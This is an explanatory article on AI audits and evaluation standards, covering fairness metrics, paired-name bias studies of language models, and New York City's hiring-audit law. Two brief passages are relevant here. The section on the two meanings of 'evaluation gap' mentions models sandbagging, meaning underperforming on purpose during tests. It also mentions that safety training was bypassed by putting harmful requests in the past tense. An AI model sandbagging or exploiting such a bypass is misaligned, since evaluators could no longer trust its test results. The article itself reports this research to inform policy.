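# The evaluation gap in AI governance: why there are no shared standards for testing AI systems for discrimination, misuse and safety

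## What is an AI audit, and what would a shared standard for one contain?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Employers use AI systems to screen job applicants, courts have used them to score defendants, and millions of people put medical questions to general-purpose chatbots. People outside the company that built such a system usually cannot tell whether it works as advertised, disadvantages some groups, or would help a user do harm, and an audit is one way to find out. The European Union, China and several US states now require testing or auditing in some form, but there is no agreement on what auditors should measure, what access they should have, or what result counts as a pass.

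Definitions of an AI audit differ slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes an audit as a formal review of compliance with standards, policies or procedures, which insiders or outsiders may carry out. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes independence in its definition, though it also discusses internal audits. Both definitions assume that there are criteria to audit against.

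An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It is a test, or a set of tests, that measures what an AI system does or can do. A benchmark is an evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, such as 500 chemistry questions and an answer key, to compare systems. Other evaluations are less structured, such as red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and change tactics as they look for inputs that make the system misbehave. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes verification, which checks whether one specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An auditor may use all of these. A benchmark score alone is not an audit, because it does not show which rule or claim it bears on or what score would have been too low.

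### Who audits, and what they examine

In a first-party assessment, a developer examines its own system. In a second-party assessment, a customer or contractor examines it, and in a third-party assessment, an outside body independent of both does. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) gives examples of each. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The consultancy ORCAA examined the candidate-screening company HireVue as a contractor, and critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. ProPublica journalists had no contract with the maker of a reoffending score when they showed that the score more often falsely flagged Black defendants than white defendants as likely to reoffend.

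Companies can use these labels loosely. Another screening company, pymetrics, funded an academic audit of its own product, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. The company then marketed the result as a "third-party audit", and many researchers objected in an open letter. Costanza-Chock and her co-authors reserve the term "third-party" for auditors with no contractual tie to the company. By that definition, an accounting firm that audits a corporation's books is a second party, because the corporation hires and pays it. Recent AI laws use the term more loosely, so readers can't tell from "third-party" alone who paid for an audit.

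Audits also differ in what they examine. Suppose one company trains a language model, a second builds a CV-screening tool on it, and an employer uses the tool to draw up shortlists. An auditor could test the model alone, for instance by checking whether its assessment of a CV changes with the name at the top. Or the auditor could study the system in use by looking at which real applicants are shortlisted. A third option is to examine a company's procedures rather than the outputs, such as who approved the release, what tests they saw and what happens to complaints. *Auditing large language models* (2023) calls these model, application and governance audits, and argues that they give effective assurance only in combination.

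A model that passes every test can still cause harm in a badly designed product, and a company with good paperwork can release a bad model. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error". Auditors still focus more on the technical parts. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, about three-quarters of auditors said they assess accuracy, fairness and training data, while about half said they look at the company's engineering process or at whether people have a way to report harm.

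### The parts of a standard

A complete audit standard would settle at least seven things. The table lists them for a company's annual accounts, where standards have long existed, and for a hiring tool.

| Part | Annual accounts | AI hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Whether the accounts give a fair picture of the company's finances | Whether the tool disadvantages women |
| Metric | The size of any errors, in money | The impact ratio: one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group |
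| Test procedure | Sample the invoices, count stock, ask banks to confirm balances | Run an agreed set of applications through the tool and count who gets through |
| Pass mark | No error large enough to mislead a reader | The lowest acceptable ratio |
| Access | Ledgers, contracts, staff | Applicants' records, the tool's scores, perhaps its code |
| Auditor | A licensed accountant with no financial stake in the company | Someone who knows statistics and employment law, and whose fee does not depend on the answer |
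| Report | A signed opinion in standard wording | What the auditor tested, on whose data, with what result and how much confidence |

In a financial audit, if a company reports stock worth $10 million and the auditor's count suggests $9.9 million, the auditor has to judge whether the $100,000 difference would change anyone's decision about the company. Accounting standards do not give a dollar threshold for this, but they set out how the auditor should choose one when planning the work and what the final opinion means, so a reader who has never met the auditor can rely on that opinion.

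Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the hiring tool passes 200 of the men and 150 of the women on to a recruiter. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. An auditor also has to decide whether 0.75 is a fail, whether to use last year's applicants or invented ones, and whether it would matter if the men had more relevant experience or if the ratio were much worse for women over 50. Two competent auditors could answer these questions differently and reach opposite conclusions, and each could honestly call the work an audit.

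### Which parts are missing for AI

Auditors have plenty of metrics to choose from, if anything too many, but common procedures are scarce. Just 7% of the auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed said they used a standardised framework and set of tools.

The most obvious thing missing is probably a pass mark. *Role of Standards* (2024), a chapter of an accountability report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, attributes this to standards bodies' reluctance to settle disputes about values. They therefore tend to publish ways to measure a risk without specifying how much of it is too much. Such standards remain useful over time, but a company can comply with one without anybody having decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. NTIA concludes that separate legal rules have to set that limit. Even for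 the most capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to validate a developer's own decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable.

In the 2022 survey, 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors lacked the data or technical access they needed, while no first-party auditors did. For frontier models, the most capable general ones, Brundage and colleagues found that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators could only send inputs and read outputs, like any customer. They usually worked under confidential, one-off contracts. They also depended on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money, which makes it awkward to publish unfavorable findings.

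Reports also lack detail. The documents that developers publish with new models sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, and often leave out the methods. The accounting firm PwC told NTIA in a public comment that, without accepted standards, the word "audit" doesn't convey how much work was done, what it covered, or what qualifications the auditor had. To fix part of this, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that would let a reader tell a light review from one deep enough to rule out deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

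A standard would also need to require audit reports to state when their conclusions lapse. Financial accounts describe a year that has ended, but developers keep changing an AI system after the auditor has left, so a conclusion can go out of date within days or weeks.

Financial auditing is an imperfect model. A profession can have all seven parts in place and still miss major fraud, as auditors did at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues trace such failures to firms that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also note that the public expects an audit to guarantee the absence of fraud, which auditors do not promise.

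### Two meanings of "evaluation gap"

Writers on AI policy use "evaluation gap" for two problems. One is the lack of common tests, criteria and qualified examiners just described. The other is that a system can do well on a test and then behave differently once people use it.

Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" to mean that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". In their chapter on capabilities, they warn that test scores often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. Elsewhere, they worry about tests that miss dangerous abilities.

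They offer three explanations. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model find the right answer by a shortcut, and models can also underperform during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Second, even a sound score may be a poor guide to behaviour in use. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Third, testers cannot foresee every use. Researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

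*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, combines the two meanings. It begins with tests that fail to anticipate real-world performance, then calls for standardised evaluations and qualified examiners. Predictive tests and shared standards are both worth having, but progress on one need not bring progress on the other. A government could create a common standard by naming one benchmark and one required score, but if the score did not predict how systems behave in use, the resulting certificates would be uninformative.

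Auditors anticipated problems with defining audits in law too narrowly and with not defining them at all. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues she worried that the law would define an audit too narrowly. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, feared that if the law required "audits" without defining them, disingenuous firms would rush to supply them. Among the people Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed, 47% wanted regulation to define what an audit entails, while 53% preferred that it only provide standards and guidelines.

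### From a field scan to audit laws

That survey was part of what its authors describe as the first comprehensive scan of the field. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or related to AI audits, interviewed ten leading figures, and sent a questionnaire to contacts at every organisation. Of the 152 people who responded, 56 had personally taken part in an audit.

The answers suggest that auditors have little power to make companies act on their findings. Some 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the company never made, and 65% said that companies would not commit to fixing problems by a set time. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, and seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Nearly all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits, though they disagreed on whether to cover all AI systems (42%) or only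 high-stakes ones (53%).

Only a few dozen people answered the auditor questions, so the 7% with a standardised framework amounts to three or four people. Most respondents were in the United States, and people who work on audits are more likely than most to favour them, so the 95% is best read as the view of the profession and its allies. The reports of ignored recommendations seem more reliable, since auditors had little to gain by admitting that their recommendations were ignored.

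In April 2023, the US agency NTIA asked for public comment on AI accountability. It received more than 1,400 responses and published the *AI Accountability Policy Report* in March 2024. The report describes accountability as a chain in which information about a system supports independent evaluation, and evaluation leads to consequences such as liability or regulatory action. The auditors of 2022 had found that last link missing. The report makes eight recommendations, including that federal agencies help write guidelines for audits and auditors and require independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed.

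Commenters disagreed on whether independent audits were possible before anyone had agreed the criteria. NTIA's chapter *AI System Evaluations* (2024) answered that an audit should at least be able to validate a company's claims about performance, limitations and governance controls. This uses the company's own claims in place of the missing criteria, so a company can make the audit easier by claiming less. Some potential auditors also had doubts. Nicola Morini Bianzino, then chief technology officer of the accounting firm EY, told Axios for *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* that AI audits might look more like risk management than a certifying mark, saying "I don't know technically how we would do that."

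Lawmakers acted without waiting for standards. New York City began requiring bias audits of hiring tools in 2023, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 introduced outside assessment for some high-risk systems. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, describes measures on auditors that three US states took in 2026. Illinois ordered annual outside audits of frontier developers, California set up an auditor registry and a process for setting standards, and Virginia commissioned a study of licensing. Formal accreditation of auditors had been among the least popular ideas in the 2022 survey.

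In Illinois, technology trade groups revived an old objection, arguing that the state's audit mandate was premature without certified auditors, audit methods or accepted safety standards. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, wrote that the statute describes "a profession that does not exist". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* counters that the audit duty begins only in 2028, which leaves time to build the profession. That start date is about eighteen months after the governor signed the statute, while an international technical standard usually takes about three years to develop, by an estimate that NTIA cites.

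*Correction to the paragraph on the survey's limits: its last sentence should read "The reports of ignored recommendations seem more solid, since auditors had little to gain by admitting them."*

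## Why is there no agreed test for discrimination?

Hiring is the area where regulators have come closest to a common test for discrimination. Since 1978, US federal agencies have applied the same rule of thumb, which uses the ratio between different groups' selection rates, and New York City bases its compulsory audits of AI hiring tools on the same ratio. But the rule leaves several choices to the auditor, and it transfers poorly to criminal courts, hospitals and chatbots.

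### The four-fifths rule

The rule sets a threshold of four-fifths, or 0.8, for the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool selects 40 men and 30 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, which is below the threshold.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on job discrimination, includes the rule in its guidelines for employers. It generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact" on the group with the lower rate (EEOC, 2024). The employer must then show that the procedure is a valid way of choosing people for the job, so a lifting test for warehouse staff might produce a ratio below 0.8 and still be lawful. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

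The ratio is unreliable when there are few applicants. If the tool had screened 10 men and 10 women and selected four of the men and three of the women, the ratio would again be 0.75, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. Even with 100 men and 100 women, the ratio can mislead. If an unbiased tool selected 35% of each sex in the long run, the ratio for one sex or the other would fall below 0.8 by chance alone in about a quarter of batches that size.

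Auditors can check for luck with a z-test, which Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, apply alongside the ratio:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and r is the selection rate for both groups together. In the example, r is 70/200 = 0.35, which gives z = 0.10/0.0675, or about 1.48. Statisticians usually require at least 1.96, which an unbiased tool would reach, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. So the tool fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap could easily be due to chance. At the same selection rates, the auditor would need about 175 applicants of each sex to reach 1.96.

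Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the tool selects 40% and 36%, the ratio is 0.9, well above the 0.8 threshold, yet z is about 5.8 and chance is not a plausible explanation. Under the EEOC guidelines, a low ratio may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small, and a ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The guidelines set no threshold for practical significance, so two auditors can reach different conclusions from the same data.

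They can also disagree about which applications to count together. The screening company pymetrics, which had marketed a study it paid for as a third-party audit, also published selection rates for all its applicants combined. It reported no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules. Bommasani and colleagues later obtained the company's records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, under an agreement that gave pymetrics no veto over the research. Across all these applications, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which confirms the company's result.

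But the US guidelines apply job by job. When the researchers took each position separately, 17.6% of those they could test had both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap for Black applicants. When hundreds of positions are tested, some will fail by chance, and correcting for this lowered the share to 10.6%. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. For Hispanic applicants, the correction lowered the share from 6.1% to 0.8%.

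A company-wide average can hide gaps within individual jobs because those gaps can offset each other. If one job selects 40% of men and 20% of women, and another does the reverse, each job has a ratio of 0.5, but the two together can have a ratio of 1. The pymetrics case also shows that leaving race out of the data is not enough to prevent adverse impact. The company scored applicants on how they played online games and tried to remove bias from each model it built.

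### Measures that conflict

Selection rates do not show whether the decisions were right. This matters a great deal for a tool that predicts which defendants will reoffend, since a mistake can keep a harmless person in jail or release a dangerous one. There are at least three ways to say that such a tool treats two groups equally:

- **Equal selection rates:** the tool flags the same share of each group as high-risk.
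- **Equal error rates:** among people who do not reoffend, the tool wrongly flags the same share of each group, and among people who do, it misses the same share.
- **Equal predictive value:** among the people the tool flags, the same share of each group goes on to reoffend.

COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica investigated, met one of these standards and failed another. ProPublica compared error rates and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score had equal predictive value, meaning that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for either group.

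Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct and that the first followed from the second. The link is an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction in any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
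- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms. Multiplying p by (1 − FNR) gives the correct flags as a share of the group. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the wrong flags as a share of the group, and dividing by (1 − p) converts them to a share of the people who did not reoffend.

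Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of Group A and 30% of Group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (0.5) | 300 (0.3) |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 240 |
| Missed | 100 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 60 |
| Positive predictive value | 400/500 = 0.80 | 240/300 = 0.80 |
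| False negative rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 60/300 = 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 60/700 = 0.086 |
| Share flagged | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in Group A as in Group B, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. The selection rates differ too. The developer could reduce Group A's false positive rate to 0.086 and keep the predictive value at 0.8, but by the same equation the tool would then miss about two-thirds of Group A's reoffenders, compared with a fifth of Group B's. In the COMPAS data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With a gap like that, no cut-off can give the two groups both equal predictive values and equal error rates.

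*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about tools that give a probability instead of a flag. It sets three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that about 70% of the people in each group who get a score of 70% go on to reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders do too. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. It can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to scores given by a human judge.

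The theorems show that one tool usually cannot pass every test for discrimination. They don't rule out testing, and a legislature or a court can decide which test governs a given use. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation about this. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

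There are reasonable arguments for each choice. Supporters of equal error rates in bail decisions argue that a harmless person should not face a greater risk of jail because of the group they belong to. Kleinberg and colleagues set out the case for calibration, which is that without it a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently by group. In hiring, a more practical consideration is that employers never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed. An auditor therefore usually can't calculate error rates, but anyone with the records can count selections.

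The outcome data may also be biased. Courts have data on arrests rather than offences, so if police arrest one group more readily, that group's base rate will look too high. Equal predictive value and equal error rates are both calculated from this data, so a tool could meet either standard and still reproduce the bias in policing.

The reply seems right, because a government that names one measure for one use has a workable test, and the United States more or less did so for hiring in 1978. But the theorems guarantee that some people will have a legitimate complaint about whichever measure a government picks, which helps explain why so few have picked one. A later government can also reverse the choice. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has asked the White House to review a plan to rescind its guidelines. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's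 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the underlying statute stays in force.

### Language models have no single decision to count

An auditor of a CV-screening tool can count how many people from each group get through. This is harder with a general-purpose language model, because it might rank CVs for one user and discuss chest pain with another, and usually nobody records the race or sex of the people affected. Researchers have mostly used question benchmarks instead, along with paired tests, which compare a model's responses to prompts that differ only in a detail such as a person's race or sex.

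The best-known question benchmark is probably BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which researchers at New York University released in 2021. It has about 58,000 multiple-choice questions about attributes such as age, race, religion and disability. A typical question might describe a 25-year-old and a 78-year-old who both asked for help with a phone, then ask which of them is bad with technology. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the older person loses marks. A second version adds a sentence that gives the answer, which sometimes contradicts the stereotype, to test whether the model follows the evidence.

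BBQ costs little to run and has an answer key, so results are easy to compare. But a model can learn to answer "can't tell" to questions like BBQ's and still rate two CVs differently because of the names on them. The questions also reflect American stereotypes, and nobody has established what score would make a model acceptable for use in hiring.

Paired tests are closer to a real decision. The tester writes two applications that differ only in the name or another sign of group membership, and counts how often they get different answers. Economists developed the method with fictitious CVs. In a 2004 experiment, employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with White-sounding names 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names.

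In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this kind of test on 14 language models. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview.

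Only pairs with different answers reveal a preference. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, there were 1,396 of these. The White-named candidate got the only "yes" in 953 of them and the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To check for chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which compares the two counts:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

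Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so this gap was almost certainly not luck.

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, one by 5.80 points.

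Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations. The results for individual models are solid, but the trend depends on a single model from 2023. The researchers also used one prompt throughout and switched off step-by-step reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5 models, so a commercial hiring product built on the same models could behave differently.

Gaps of this size are hard to judge because the gap in percentage points does not, by itself, show whether a model would fail the four-fifths rule. If half of the White-named applicants get a "yes" from a model, a gap of 2.12 points means an impact ratio of about 0.96, well above four-fifths. In the 2004 experiment the gap was only about 3.2 points, but employers called back so few people that the ratio was about 0.67.

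Vohra and Ravikiran reached a different result in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). They tested decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name, and registered their comparisons in advance. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a later paper that reviews such audits. Asking the model to rate applicants instead of ranking them affected the results about as much as the applicants' group did. This makes it harder to write a standard, because rating and ranking are both natural ways to use a model in hiring.

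In a third experiment, as in the pymetrics data, the average hid differences. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) summarises a paper published in November in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers had six language models write 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, with gender assigned at random, and then studied how models scored them. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

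These studies do not agree on which group, if any, current models put at a disadvantage. The review in the pain-management paper cites one audit of 750,000 prompts in which models favoured White female names and another in which Black women got the worst advice. Some of these findings may not actually conflict. Many of the gaps Gao and colleagues found were below one percentage point, which a smaller study could easily miss. An average across occupations can also be near zero even when a test of one type of job shows a clear gap.

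But part of the conflict comes from the tests themselves. In another study in the same review, Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts to compare different ways of signalling the same group. The signals changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, so the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on which signal the researchers used. A developer who can choose the signal, the prompt and the question format can probably find a combination that makes a model look fair. A standard could specify all three, but developers might then tune their models to that one combination.

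Paired tests can also miss bias that develops during use. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago had language models play a hiring game. The candidates belonged to four invented ethnic groups and were equally likely to succeed in any job. The models assigned them to jobs and learned whether each hire had worked out. Human players had formed stereotypes from a few unlucky hires, and the researchers concluded that the models were even more prone to this. A test before release could not have included these groups, since they did not exist.

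### Missing demographic data

To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and this information is often missing. In the pymetrics records, race was missing for about 60% of applications and gender for 52%. Each employer decided whether pymetrics could collect this data, and applicants could decline to give it. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where too few people had reported their race, so they could calculate a result for Black applicants at only 772 of the 1,746 positions.

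Missing answers can also distort the results. In the earlier example, a tool selected 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. If all the men state their sex but only 50 of the women do, including 20 of the 30 who were selected, the women's selection rate appears to be 40%. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 1, although the tool has not changed. If a different 50 women answered, the ratio could fall well below 0.75.

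Auditors can try to infer the missing information, but they will make mistakes. In the experiment with 35,280 CVs, a classifier still identified the assigned gender 81% of the time after the researchers had removed direct references to it. A screening tool could therefore detect gender without being designed to, but an auditor who relied on the classifier would put about one person in five in the wrong group.

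Paired tests avoid the problem because the tester invents the applicants. But they don't show what happens to real applicants, and the tester has no name to change when a tool scores people on games, as the one from pymetrics does.

US guidelines give employers a reason to keep records. If an employer has no data on adverse impact and employs unusually few people from some group, federal agencies may infer that the employer's selection process is at fault. In July 2026, however, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the annual reports in which large employers break down their workforce by race and sex. Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so nobody could calculate an impact ratio from them. A separate plan on the agency's agenda matters more for auditors. According to the National Law Review, it would drop the requirement that employers keep the records needed to analyse selection by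 race, sex and ethnicity.

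## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or staff up for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection issued two rounds of draft rules and began enforcing the law in July 2023. Over the next sixteen months, researchers searching for the audits found them from only 31 organisations.

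### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to give job applicants a score, ranking, category or recommendation. It applies to jobs based at a New York City office at least part of the time, and to remote jobs attached to one. Employers need an audit if they use the software at any stage of screening, even if it only helps decide who gets an interview. They do not need one to search a bank of CVs for people to approach, because those people have not applied.

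The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. A vendor can also commission the audit of its own tool, which Costanza-Chock and colleagues would call a second-party audit.

At a minimum, the auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The employer must post the ratios on the jobs pages of its website, along with the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool and the qualities it assesses, although a general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but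 the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires one.

Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and the city told employers that the law does not require them to act on an audit's findings. One worked example in the city's rules is an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer that published these results could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Anti-discrimination law would still apply, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles those claims.

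### Employers decide whether it applies

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the department's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

If an employer bases its hiring decisions 40% on a software score, 30% on a recruiter's reading of the CV and 30% on an interview, the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to a third each, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same and most of the decisions probably are too. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to report that decision to anyone.

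The rules also allow wide choice in the data used for an audit. An auditor can pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed some of its own records or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum contribution, and the employers need not be hiring for similar jobs. A company that supplied 200 records out of 100,000 could post the overall ratio as its audit. Pooling can hide gaps in individual jobs, as the pymetrics records showed.

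If there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data instead. The department has not defined statistical significance, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where the data came from.

### 18 reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In autumn 2023, 155 trained students at Cornell University searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and 11 employers had posted both. Some employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so there were only 13 different reports.

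About a third of these employers had no vacancy in New York at the time. Of the 267 that had one, 14 (5%) had posted an audit report. Most of the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about, for example, warehouse work. The researchers also added employers they already knew had posted audits, which if anything raises the figure.

It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law, but Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can tell. They list seven reasons why a document might be missing:

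- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit and is keeping it back.
- It sends its notices by email or post.
- It posted the documents somewhere the students did not look.

Some of these are violations and some are not, but outsiders cannot tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". They can count employers that complied, but not those that broke the law, because only the employers know whether the law covers them. Consumer Reports emailed employers on the researchers' behalf, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

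Some employers appear to have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, possibly most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

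Employers have a motive to hide a poor audit result, because a rejected applicant could use a low published ratio as evidence in court. Wright and colleagues argue that a federal lawsuit could cost much more than the city's fines, which come to at most $547,500 a year for one daily violation. Hiding the result may therefore be cheaper. But the first federal settlement over biased hiring software, in 2023, was for $365,000, so the size of the fine may matter less than the small chance of having to pay it. When the study came out, Wright and colleagues knew of no complaint made to the department under the law.

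### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. There is no central register, so six researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities spent hundreds of hours searching company websites and copying the results into one dataset. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job separately. Eleven firms carried out the audits, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports.

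Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants and 16% used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the rest used. Some of the test data was close to meaningless. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, so any gap between groups was due to chance rather than the tool.

Even with real records, the required measure can miss disparities in whom employers select. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25.

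More than half of the audits (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, but they counted individual ratios rather than audits. A full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations. If each had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of full audits would have at least one. The newer sample is also much larger.

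Gerchick and colleagues then looked at missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknowns far outnumbered everyone else. To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, and calculated that group's lowest and highest possible selection rates:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

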